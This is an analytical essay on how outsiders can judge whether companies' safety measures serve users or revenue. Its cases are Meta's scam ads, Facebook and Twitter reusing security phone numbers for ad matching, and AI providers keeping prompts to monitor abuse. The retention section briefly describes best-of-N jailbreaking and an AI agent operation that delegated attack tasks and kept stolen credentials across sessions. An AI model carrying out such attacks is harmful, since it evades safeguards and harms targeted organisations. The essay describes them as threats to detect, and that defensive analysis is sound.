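Suppose an outside audit of document deletion costs $3 million a year, and a good reputation for privacy brings either company $2 million in extra subscriptions. The sincere company also values the protection itself at $2 million. Its total gain is $4 million, so it pays for the audit, while the insincere company does not. Both would pay for the audit at $1 million, and neither would at $5 million.

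Spence also found cases in which everyone pays for a signal that conveys no information. If half the workers are less productive and the employer assumes that anyone without the qualification is in that half, all the workers will get it as long as it costs them less than 0.5 in the model's units. A privacy badge could spread in the same way, because companies would worry about how they looked without one. Sometimes no suitable signal exists. If workers could buy only 1 or 3 units of education, one unit would not set the productive workers apart, and three would cost them too much. A sincere company may likewise be limited to promises that any company could make and sacrifices that would ruin it.

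When the company pays also matters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal in AI:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is costly to break.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, like investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time.

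The app company's promise to delete documents constrains it only if someone could catch it breaking the promise. If there is a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the company $10 million, the expected cost of breaking the promise is just $500,000. An annual audit costs money even if the company does nothing wrong.

Whether a company adopts a safeguard can also depend on its business model rather than its sincerity. An app with no advertisers gives up nothing by promising to keep identity documents out of advertising, while an ad-funded company may give up a lot, however sincere its managers are. Similarly, OpenAI withholds ads in ChatGPT from accounts judged to be under 18, which is a costly signal only to the extent that those ads would have made money.

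Advertiser verification is an example of a costly safeguard. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports that Google said in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and that by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta learned from a vendor that did this work for Google that verification would cost at least $20 per advertiser. According to an internal document, that was too expensive, though Meta told Reuters that it turned the vendor down because its process was too slow. The contrast is some evidence that Google valued the protection more. But Google may also have had less revenue to lose from unverified advertisers, or more to gain from looking trustworthy.

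Meta nearly adopted the same safeguard. A strategy document from November 2024 proposed a public goal of verifying all advertisers "in order to better negotiate with lawmakers". Staff planned to announce it in 2025, but the company's leadership changed its mind. If Meta had gone ahead, outsiders would have seen an expensive measure that no law required and might have taken it as proof that the company cared about its users. The prospect of softer regulation had given a company more to gain from imitating a safety measure, and outsiders could not see how much more.

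### Signs that companies know about

Once a company knows which sign outsiders are checking, it can improve that sign without changing much else. Meta did this with its Ad Library in Japan. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to look for scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Reuters reports that one memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in a week, with none in the last four days of that week. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing.

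Before the clean-up, an empty search result was much more likely if Meta had few scam ads than if it had many. Afterwards, popular searches could come back empty even if many scam ads remained, so an empty result was weaker evidence that Meta had few. Meta's spokesman replied that there really were fewer scam ads because the company had removed them from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but it doesn't show how many remained under search terms that nobody had checked.

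An unexpected test is harder for a company to prepare for. In an experiment included in work reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought Facebook and Instagram ads promising a 10% weekly return. The ads ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil and reached more than 20,000 people. The experiment showed that Meta's defences could fail, but not how often, because Horwitz deliberately bought the ads through agency accounts with special protection from automatic removal.

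Outsiders can also vary their tests, or choose signs that are hard to fake. A company can pass a regulator's check of the same ten keywords every time by dealing with only those keywords. If the regulator instead draws new ones each month from users' complaints, the easiest way to pass may be to remove the scams.

### Measures that the law requires

A measure required by law is weak evidence of motive because sincere and insincere companies both have reason to adopt it. In Taiwan, regulators told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, according to Reuters, and the company verified advertisers before the deadline. Almost any company would have done the same, whether or not it cared about scam victims.

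A company's actions beyond its legal duty are more informative than its compliance. Meta's tests found that advertiser verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it, and the documents indicate that Meta could have introduced it in any other country within six weeks. Meta verified advertisers only where the law required it, apart from paid badges and voluntary checks on some large advertisers. Its systems showed the ads blocked in Taiwan to more users elsewhere, which recovered much of the lost revenue. This conduct is much stronger evidence about Meta's priorities than its compliance in Taiwan, though Meta disputes that its policy was to act only when forced.

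The same approach works for a single feature. If the law requires the app to delete identity documents within 30 days, deleting them on day 30 shows little more than that the company follows the law. Deleting them after one day is better evidence that it cares about users, though it may just want to avoid liability for a breach. Keeping them for 90 days is evidence that it doesn't care, and the evidence is stronger if the company uses the documents after the deadline.

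An outsider needs to know exactly what the duty covers and when it began. For example, Abdullahi reports that the EU's preliminary findings against Meta also call for easier reporting of scam ads. A reporting button added after those findings is therefore weaker evidence of Meta's motives than one added before the investigation opened in 2024.

### Carelessness

The app's vague statement of purpose could be deliberate, to leave room for advertising, or a junior lawyer could have copied it from another company's policy.

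Careless wording brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. In the worked example, 40% of safety-driven companies and 80% of revenue-driven ones used vague wording. If those figures applied only to companies that chose their wording carefully, and half the companies of each kind instead copied templates, 90% of which were vague, the overall shares using vague wording would be 65% and 85%. The ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.76, so vague wording would still be evidence of a revenue motive, but only slightly.

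A long run of mistakes that all bring in revenue does not prove that a company made them deliberately. The pattern looks suspicious because careless mistakes should sometimes lose the company money. But even an honest company could end up with mostly profitable mistakes, because companies watch their income closely and quickly fix anything that reduces it, while a mistake that brings in money may go unnoticed for years.

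How a company responds after someone points out a problem is better evidence. *European Commission* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Commission said the risk from scam ads had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessment reports. If the final decision confirms this, it would be hard to believe that Meta simply overlooked the risk, because the company had identified it itself. Meta could still have tried to reduce the risk and failed, so the fact that the risk persisted does not by itself prove that revenue was the reason.

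### Choosing the prior odds

The worked example started with even odds, but an outsider may have good reason to start with different ones. An ad-funded company has more to gain from identity data than one funded by subscriptions. A company that has used safety data for advertising before is more likely to do so than one that hasn't.

Spence separates signals, which people can change, from indices, which they can't, and counts a person's past record as an index. A company can't change its past conduct the way it can rewrite its privacy policy. But that conduct may still be mixed evidence of its motives. For example, Meta began requiring identity documents from political advertisers in 2018 but later decided against checking everyone.

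The table shows how much the starting point matters. The middle column uses the app's combined ratio of 3, after the correction for dependence. The last column uses a ratio of 100, which might come from a leaked memo explaining why managers approved the check. Both columns are calculated as if safety and revenue were the only explanations.

| Probability of safety at the start | After the app's three signs | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
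|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 80% | 92% | Over 99% |

Evidence as strong as the memo leads people to agree even if they started with very different views. After correctly weighing the app's three signs, a sceptic still thinks revenue is the more likely motive, while someone who trusted the company is nearly certain the motive is safety.

Critics of this method object that it prejudges the case. If outsiders begin by suspecting every ad-funded company, an honest newcomer has to produce more evidence than a subscription service with the same identity check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same worry about criminal trials, where a higher prior for some demographic groups would put their innocent members at greater risk of conviction. It also describes a woman hit by a bus in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. Most people feel that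 the 80% figure alone should not win her a case against that company.

The objection has less force when the prior comes from the company's own conduct. A company also chooses its business model, whereas people don't choose their demographic group. But the choice of comparison group is still partly arbitrary. The app belongs with ad-funded services, new companies and services with many teenage users, and each group might suggest a different prior. Giving every explanation the same probability is also arbitrary, because the result depends on how many explanations someone lists. Safety gets 50% if revenue is the only other explanation, and 33% if fear of a fine is added.

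Mortera and Dawid accept that jurors may reasonably have different prior odds. A researcher can therefore publish the likelihood ratio separately and show the result for a range of priors, as in the table. The researcher also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If an old advertising scandal has already lowered the prior, it cannot also count as a new sign against the company.

How sure an outsider needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who thinks a wrongful finding is nine times as bad as a missed violation should wait until the probability of a violation is above 90%. Someone deciding whether to upload a passport can refuse on much weaker evidence. If there is a 25% chance that the app's check is revenue-driven, refusing makes sense for anyone who thinks handing a passport to such a company is more than three times as bad as missing out on a safe app.

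## Scope creep: safety data put to other uses

Secondary use is any use of data beyond the purpose for which a company requested it. A user who gives an app a phone number to secure an account can only guess what the company will do with it next year. Even an outsider who catches a company using safety data for advertising may not find out when or why it decided to do so.

### Creep and concealment

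Scope creep, or function creep, is the spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond those announced at the start. In *The Concept of Function Creep*, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops writes that hundreds of publications a year use the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. An article from the AI Now Institute quotes his definition of it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

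The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. Feeding phone checks into an advertising database as well transforms that activity and is therefore creep, while making the checks faster is not. The change is imperceptible if it arrives in steps that users don't notice and so have no chance to object to.

Koops also asks why people call some expansions creep and others innovation. Suppose the app's safety team starts texting users whose passwords have turned up in a leak. That is also a new use of their phone numbers, but few users would complain.

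Scope creep requires a change in what the system does. If the app's executives planned the ad matching before launch and left it off the sign-up screen, the system didn't change, and the company concealed part of what it did. The difference matters for judging motive, because creep implies that the company first introduced the phone check for some other reason. If the company concealed the ad matching, advertising was a consideration from the beginning and safety may be a pretext, although the company could also have wanted both.

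The AI Now Institute article argues that people should expect repurposing rather than treat it as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. If so, even companies that sincerely collected data for safety will often use the data for other purposes, and one case of creep is weaker evidence of why a company collected it.

### Purpose limitation

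The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts secondary use through a principle called purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later processing it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A company can still put the data to a new use if the user consents, if EU or national law specifically provides for it, or if the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

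Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility, and others may count too. Suppose the app requested a phone number for two-factor authentication, a login method that asks for a second proof, such as a texted code, as well as a password. It now wants to match the number against advertisers' lists:

- **The link between the purposes.** Securing an account has little to do with selling ads. Recognising a banned user who tries to return would be much closer.
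- **The context of collection.** The user was answering a security prompt and had no reason to expect advertising.
- **The nature of the data.** A phone number is less sensitive than health or biometric data, which favours the company.
- **The consequences for the user.** Companies that already hold the number can pick this person out for ads. Some users may also avoid two-factor authentication if they hear about it.
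- **The safeguards.** Encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes, can help the company's case.

There is no formula for combining the factors, but the search for banned users would probably pass and the ad matching would probably fail. Even when a new use passes, Article 13(3) requires the company to tell users about the new purpose before using their data for it, and outsiders can look for that notice and its date.

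Whether a company meets the compatibility rule does not show its motive. A company that cares only about advertising can announce both purposes when it asks for the number, so that it has no new purpose to justify later. It is also possible to care about users and still break the rule by giving too many teams access to one database.

### How a phone number finds an account

Advertisers often have their customers' phone numbers already. A shoe shop might have collected 200,000 of them from delivery forms, and contact-list matching lets it reach those customers on a platform they use. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, a guide for companies that advertise in ChatGPT, gives the formatting rules for such lists. With hashed phone numbers, the usual process is as follows:

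1. The shop writes every number in one standard format, with a plus sign and country code but no spaces or punctuation. For example, (650) 555-0123 becomes +16505550123.
2. It runs each number through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into a string of 64 characters. The same number always produces the same string, while changing one digit produces a completely different one.
3. It uploads the strings to the platform.
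4. The platform applies the same function to the phone numbers in its users' accounts.
5. It looks for strings that appear in both sets. Each shared string points to an account whose number is on the shop's list.
6. It groups those accounts into an audience. The shop can aim ads at the audience, exclude it or bid more to reach it, but does not see who is in it.

Hashing hides the numbers less well than it seems to. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that hashes a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds and see which ones produce the uploaded strings. Facebook told advertisers that it encrypted their lists. In fact, according to Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook’s targeted advertising*, it hashed them without a salt, which is extra data that makes such lookups harder. (PII stands for personally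 identifying information.)

Safety data enters the process in the fourth step. A platform may hold one phone number from a user's profile, another for login codes and a third from a friend's address book. Neither the shop nor the user can tell which number produced a match.

### Testing Facebook from outside

Venkatadri and colleagues found a way to learn which phone numbers Facebook used. When an advertiser uploaded a list, Facebook displayed its "potential reach", an estimate of how many people on the list were active each day. In principle, an outsider could add one number to a list and see whether the estimate went up. But Facebook had blurred the estimates, so the researchers first had to work out how it had done so.

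Researchers uploaded thousands of lists drawn from the contact details of friends and family who already used Facebook. They found that Facebook rounded the true count in steps of two, adjusted it by a random amount from a range of 20 values, and rounded the result to the nearest ten. The random amount depended on the exact contents of the list, so uploading the same list again gave the same answer.

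Adding a fake phone number to a list changed the random amount without adding a person. The researchers made each fake by putting 20 random digits after Italy's country code, which is far too long for a real Italian number. Combining 50 fakes in pairs gave them 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 estimates for a single list. The spread of those estimates revealed changes in the underlying count.

To test one number, the researchers needed a list whose match count was just below a rounding threshold, so that one more match would raise the rounded count by two. In a range of 20, that shift should reduce the number of samples showing the lowest estimate by about 123, a tenth of the 1,225 samples. They counted any drop of more than 90 as a match. In a trial, the test matched all five of the researchers' own numbers and addresses and none of the invented ones.

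For the main experiment, the researchers bought SIM cards and discarded any number that already matched a Facebook user. They gave each remaining number to Facebook in only one way, then checked daily for about a month whether advertisers could use it. They did the same with some email addresses. The accounts had the strictest available privacy settings, except in the baseline test of profile details.

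| How Facebook could obtain the phone number or email address | Result |
|---|---|
| The user added it to a profile and verified it | Usable within 6 days |
| The user gave it for two-factor authentication | Usable after 22 days |
| The user gave it for alerts about unfamiliar logins | Usable after 17 days |
| The user gave it to the Messenger app for text messages | Usable after 9 days |
| A friend's phone contacts included it | Usable after at most 36 days |
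| The user gave it to WhatsApp | Not usable after a month |
| An advertiser uploaded it next to a known email address | Not usable after a month |

The number from a friend's contacts did not appear on the user's profile or in the archive of personal data that Facebook let the user download.

The researchers then bought ads aimed at the contact details that had matched, bidding four times the default price. Ads reached the test accounts through the two-factor number, the login alerts and the friend's contacts, but not through the profile or Messenger. Even in the successful campaigns, fewer than half of the different ads arrived. A rival advertiser may have outbid the researchers, so a missing ad is weak evidence that no match exists.

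The study was too small to show how often Facebook used security numbers or under what conditions. The researchers used three of their own accounts and tried only one or two contact details for most sources. The WhatsApp result covers one setup. The tests that relied on estimates of potential reach ended before March 2018, and Facebook later removed these estimates for uploaded lists. The method detects only contact-list matching, so it could not show whether Facebook used the same data for other kinds of ad targeting.

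A match is still much better evidence than the absence of one. In the worked example of the invented app, researchers find an advertising link at 20% of safety-driven companies and 80% of revenue-driven ones, so a link is four times as likely to be found if the company is driven by revenue. If the test misses half of all real links, those figures fall to 10% and 40%, but the ratio stays the same. Missed links therefore make a negative result weaker evidence without weakening a positive one, as long as the test raises no false alarms.

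### The Facebook and Twitter cases

In July 2019, the US government sued Facebook, alleging that it had taken phone numbers provided for two-factor authentication and used them for advertising (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019). In the complaint, quoted in World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, the government accused Facebook of not effectively disclosing this use between November 2015 and March 2018. The settlement barred Facebook from using such numbers for advertising. It also included a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier privacy order, a separate charge from the one about security numbers.

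The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) gives more detail about Twitter. Twitter asked for phone numbers or email addresses through three kinds of security prompt. It let advertisers match lists of email addresses starting in January 2014 and lists of phone numbers starting in September 2014. Some of the lists came from data brokers.

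| Reason Twitter gave | Start of the prompts | Users who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | May 2013 | About 2 million |
| Unlocking an account after suspicious activity | December 2013 | About 104 million, counted from September 2014 |
| Recovering an account after losing a password | June 2015 for phone numbers, April 2018 for email | About 37 million |

Until September 2019, Twitter did not mention advertising in any of these prompts, so an outsider who read only the prompts would not have learned about it. Twitter's privacy policy did say that it used contact information to keep accounts secure and to show more relevant ads. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rejected that as a defence, because broad claims in a long document do not override a specific statement that users see when they hand over their data.

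The complaint also applied an American counterpart of the compatibility test. Twitter had joined Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. Its rules barred companies from processing data in ways incompatible with the purpose they had collected it for, unless the person had later authorised the use. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that using the data for advertising was incompatible with collecting it for account security, and that no user had authorised it.

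Twitter settled for $150 million, or just over a dollar for each of the more than 140 million people affected. Its advertising revenue in 2019 was $2.99 billion, so the penalty came to about 18 days of ad sales. The complaint contains no estimate of how much the security data had earned. According to the FTC, the order also required Twitter to:

- stop profiting from the deceptively collected data;
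- tell users that it had misused their contact details;
- offer forms of two-factor authentication that do not need a phone number;
- limit employees' access to personal data;
- run a privacy and security programme and report data breaches.

The FTC added that an independent assessor would have to review Twitter's privacy and security.

### Pretext, opportunism or poor separation

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that Twitter had obtained the data "on the pretext of harnessing it for security purposes". The complaint does not establish a pretext, if that means a stated reason that fails to explain the conduct. The government had to show that Twitter misled people about how it would use their data, not that it built the prompts for advertisers. The FTC accepted that Twitter also used the data for protection.

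The dates help distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one. When Twitter introduced two-factor authentication in May 2013, advertisers could not match phone numbers, and would not be able to until 16 months later. Twitter may already have been planning the tool, but the gap makes it less likely that ad matching was the reason for the prompt. By the time Twitter started asking for recovery numbers in June 2015, both matching tools were running and each new number could be useful to advertisers straight away, so a commercial motive is more plausible. But services without ads also need a way to let people back in when they lose their passwords.

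The prompt for locked accounts is harder to judge. It brought in most of the contact details, and people had to respond to it to regain full access. A broader definition of "suspicious activity" would have locked more accounts and produced more phone numbers. The complaint does not cover how Twitter chose its definition or whether anyone in advertising helped decide it.

Poor internal separation of data could explain how Twitter came to use security data for advertising without anyone deciding to reuse it. Suppose a company stores one phone number per account and its ad system reads that field. Unless an engineer also records why the user gave the number, the ad system will treat a number given for login security like any other. Twitter said in 2019 that it had shared the data with advertisers "unintentionally", according to Axios' *Twitter to pay $150M for violating FTC privacy order* (2022).

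That account is harder to accept because the use went on for more than five years, while Twitter was under a 2011 order that forbade it to misrepresent how it protected phone numbers and email addresses. Even if the original connection was an accident, the order gave the company a legal reason to look for it. Advertising revenue may help explain why nobody did, though honest companies can also fail to notice profitable mistakes.

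Venkatadri and colleagues found that contact details on a Facebook profile became usable only after the user had verified them. Facebook's system, or the way it stored the data, therefore excluded details that might be wrong, but not details that people had given for security. This looks more like a choice than a lack of controls, though a single database of verified details could produce the same result.

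The wording of Facebook's security prompt also suggests that its writer had uses beyond security in mind, though not necessarily advertising. On the website, the company told users that confirming a number would help them reset a password, find friends, and "get SMS updates and more". The words "and more" linked to its data policy.

For both companies, later opportunism or poor separation fits the public evidence better than the idea that the security checks existed for advertisers. An investigator would need internal records to choose between those two explanations. A design document that listed security numbers as a source for ad matching would point to opportunism. If engineers' messages showed surprise at the connection, poor separation would be more likely.

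### Three protective products

A login check needs only a phone number, but some protective products need data on much of what a person does. Facebook's Onavo Protect, Avast's antivirus software and General Motors' OnStar Smart Driver all collected such data, and the companies or their owners used it commercially.

Onavo Protect was a free virtual private network (VPN), a service that sends a phone's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to the provider's servers. Facebook bought the companies behind it in 2013. Its app store listings promised to keep users and their data safe. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc* (2023), two Meta subsidiaries admitted the listings were liable to mislead the public because they did not properly disclose the other uses of the data.

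Onavo Protect collected the names of other apps on the phone, how long people used them and what they did in them, and the exact addresses of web pages they visited. Meta could combine this with a user's Facebook account. Meta used anonymised, aggregated statistics for advertising and marketing, product improvement and commercial strategy. Internal documents described the app as "a business intelligence tool" with a sample of users about whom the company could "know nearly everything they are doing on their mobile device".

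The subsidiaries paid A$10 million each. Australians had installed the app about 271,000 times during the relevant period. To learn that their data would go to Meta, they had to open 12 pages of terms and then follow a link to a 10-page privacy policy. But the parties agreed that the listings were not deliberately misleading, and the Federal Court of Australia noted that there was no evidence that senior managers at the two subsidiaries were involved. A Meta spokesperson told Information Age that the app was a useful VPN and worked properly as a security tool (*Meta slapped with $20m fine*).

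Meta's reply doesn't address its motive, because a VPN can protect its users' traffic even if its owner runs it mainly to study rival apps. The internal description makes it likely that market intelligence was a main reason for offering the service free. The listings could be unintentionally misleading, because the people who wrote them may not have been the ones who decided why Meta wanted the app.

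The other two cases led to settlements with the FTC. In 2024, the agency alleged that Avast had collected people's browsing histories through its antivirus software and browser extensions while promising to protect them from online tracking. Between 2014 and 2020, Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold browsing data to more than 100 other companies. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data from Avast-branded products for advertising.

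In 2025, the FTC accused General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar of selling drivers' location and driving data without proper consent. GM had presented its Smart Driver feature as a way for people to assess and improve their driving. According to the FTC, the company recorded precise locations as often as every three seconds, as well as hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. It sold data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover. The settlement banned GM from giving such data to these agencies for five years.

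What happened after the data businesses ended gives a rough version of the but-for test:

- Avast closed Jumpshot in 2020 but kept offering its antivirus software. The protection evidently did not depend on those sales.
- Onavo Protect did not continue as an ordinary VPN without the data collection. The ACCC's *$20m penalty for Meta companies for conduct liable to mislead consumers*, published by Australia's competition and consumer regulator, records that the service ended in May 2019.
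- GM ended Smart Driver in 2024, the same year it stopped sharing the data with the agencies. The wider OnStar service, including its emergency help, carried on.

On this evidence, Avast's data sales look like scope creep from an established protective product, while Onavo Protect looks like a product that Meta kept mainly for its data. Smart Driver is less clear. Bad publicity makes both closures harder to interpret, because a company might drop a feature that customers no longer trust even if it had built the feature to make them safer.

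### ChatGPT's custom audiences

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. About three months later, a panel for uploading lists of email addresses or phone numbers appeared in OpenAI's advertising tool, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self serve expands* (2026). In October, *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) relayed a report that the data company LiveRamp was expanding its work with OpenAI so that advertisers could target their customers in ChatGPT.

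The same month, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) described two ads that the technology news site 404 Media had bought in ChatGPT. The ads warned users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats. The site asked to reach people discussing privacy or current technology by supplying "context hints", which describe relevant conversations. At least one of the ads appeared.

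Cox also explains how advertisers can upload contact details, but the hints he describes for the two ads concerned topics. The purchase therefore showed that an outsider could place ads by topic, but not that a particular phone number would match, let alone one someone had given for security.

OpenAI accepts both hashed lists and lists of plain numbers. It did not tell Cox whether it hashes the plain ones when they arrive. Its guide says it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours. Advertisers can use an audience only if it has at least 25,000 matched users, so no one can aim an ad at one person by uploading a single number.

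OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, require advertisers to use their own customer data and forbid lists bought from data brokers, which Twitter had allowed. They also ban attempts to identify OpenAI's users. But under the terms, advertisers provide their lists for the "development, provision, and improvement" of OpenAI's products or services, which is much broader than building one audience. Venkatadri and colleagues had tested whether Facebook learned new contact details from advertisers' uploads, and found no sign of it in their one test. OpenAI's terms do not explicitly rule out using uploads that way.

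OpenAI does not say in the guide or the terms which phone numbers it compares with the lists. A user might have given a number to log in, to receive security codes or for some other reason. It is therefore unknown whether advertisers can reach people through login or security numbers.

The Facebook method would be difficult to repeat with OpenAI's audience tools. For small lists, OpenAI's guide mentions only a status such as "Ready" or "Too small", not an estimate. In theory, a researcher with a list of 24,999 matches could add one test number and see whether the status changed. But the researcher would need contact details for thousands of real ChatGPT users, and the terms forbid extracting data from the tools. OpenAI may also blur the threshold, as Facebook blurred its estimates.

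OpenAI could settle the matter more easily by stating which numbers it matches. Its silence is weak evidence, because whoever wrote the advertiser's guide may not have thought about login numbers. If OpenAI confirmed that it matches login numbers, a request for them that began years before ChatGPT had ads would look more like scope creep, while one introduced alongside the matching tool would raise more suspicion that advertisers were part of the reason for it.

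## How long the data is kept and who holds it

A company that monitors users for safety has to keep some of their data for a while, because detecting abuse, investigating it and hearing appeals all take time. Safety justifies keeping data for as long as it is needed for one of those tasks. Any longer period needs another explanation, which could be a legal duty, a feature that users like, a commercial use or the company's failure to write a deletion program.

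### The retention test

Outsiders can compare how long the data is needed for safety with how long the company keeps it. Suppose a video and messaging app logs who sends links to whom, to catch accounts that spam thousands of people. Its detector compares each account's activity over 14 days. Staff review flagged accounts within a week, banned users have 30 days to appeal, and the company decides appeals within ten days. According to its privacy policy, the app deletes all logs after a year.

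| Day | What happens | Logs that the safety purpose still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A user sends a link | All of them |
| 14 | The detector finishes its comparison | Those of flagged accounts |
| 21 | Staff decide whom to ban | Those of banned accounts |
| 51 | The deadline for appeals passes | Those in open appeals |
| 61 | The app decides the last appeal | None |
| 365 | The app deletes the logs | None |

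The app keeps each user's log for 365 days. Safety requires keeping a banned user's log for 61 days if the user appeals on the last possible day, and the log of a user who is never flagged is useful for only 14. Since the detector flags few people, outsiders can learn more about the company from how it treats unflagged users' data than from how it treats suspects' data.

Keeping the data for extra time doesn't prove a commercial motive. Spammers may come back after six months, engineers may need old examples to test a new detector, and a law may set a minimum period. But these reasons usually cover only part of the data. The risk of returning spammers is a reason to keep a short record of banned accounts, but not a year of everyone's contacts. A team that recommends friends or sells ads would find those contacts useful.

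How long detection takes depends on how slowly an attacker works. Suppose an attacker spreads *n* requests evenly over *T* days, and a detector has to see *k* of them together to recognise the attack. A company that keeps every request for *R* days can see about *nR*/*T* of them at any one time, so it needs:

*R* ≥ *kT*/*n*

If the attacker sends 60 requests over 90 days and the detector needs ten, 15 days of data are enough. Seven days of data would include only four or five requests. Keeping data beyond 15 days would help only against slower attackers, but an attacker who knows the retention period can slow down on purpose. A company therefore has an honest reason to keep somewhat more data than past attacks required, and to be vague about how its detector works. Outsiders can still ask whether the period roughly suits the kind of abuse the company describes.

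### Duration, custody, access and use

A short retention period does little to protect users if the app copies every phone number into its ad system within a second. Outsiders can ask about four things: duration (how long the company keeps the data), custody (whose servers hold it and who controls them), access (which people and software can read it), and use (what else the company may do with it). The GDPR's purpose limitation rule applies to use.

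How long a provider keeps data and who can read it can vary independently. One provider might store a law firm's documents for a year, encrypted with keys that only the firm controls, so the provider holds the documents but its staff cannot read them. Another might delete the same documents after a day but let its product team read them before then. The law firm would probably prefer the first arrangement, despite the longer retention.

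Many businesses that use AI models avoid these questions by asking for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them. The provider then can't read or reuse the data later, or lose it in a breach, but it also has no history to check for misuse.

### The rule for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological misuse, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from both for 30 days on every platform that offered them. This 30-day rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos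 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analyst firm's guide for corporate buyers. Customers could keep ZDR by staying on older Claude models.

The stated reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, so the requests have to be stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. It also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns.

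Anthropic later added stolen credentials to its reasons. A thief using a bank's login looks like the bank, and may be detectable only by a change from the bank's normal traffic. Anthropic's September threat report also described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

These are good reasons to keep data for some time, but they don't explain why the period is 30 days. An attacker could send hundreds of versions of a prompt within an hour, so a day of data might be enough to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, but an espionage campaign could go on for months. OpenAI also keeps its ordinary abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, so the figure may be a convenient round number that both companies use. The period would look proportionate to the threats Anthropic lists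 whether it was calculated or conventional.

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic said it would delete the data automatically after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Retained data from customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud would be stored on those platforms.

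The rule has an exception for flagged conversations, and Anthropic's page on the rule gives no final date for deleting them. A false alarm could therefore leave a customer's confidential document with the company for much longer than a month. Outsiders also had no way to confirm that the access log was complete.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses generally understood the safety case, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that retained data. Adding another trusted data vendor meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. Some also had to follow strict rules on who could see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person might need to review an alert, but required that person to be one of their own staff. Customers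 also raised questions about GDPR compliance, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

### Monitoring without custody

These objections were mostly about who held the data and who could access it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic responded with designs in which automated systems look for patterns across many requests while the customer holds the data.

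OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes roughly the following process:

1. The customer stores its prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
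3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, but not the conversation. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account.
5. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

OpenAI makes an exception for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps them for manual review even under ZDR, because the law requires the company to report apparent cases.

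Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, 13 days after OpenAI's preview. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypt it with their own keys and prevent Anthropic's staff from reviewing it. Automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic. When they find something, they alert the customer, whose own staff take over. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, although customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and transfers.

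The table compares the June rule with the two later designs, assuming that customers choose to store the data themselves.

| Question | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
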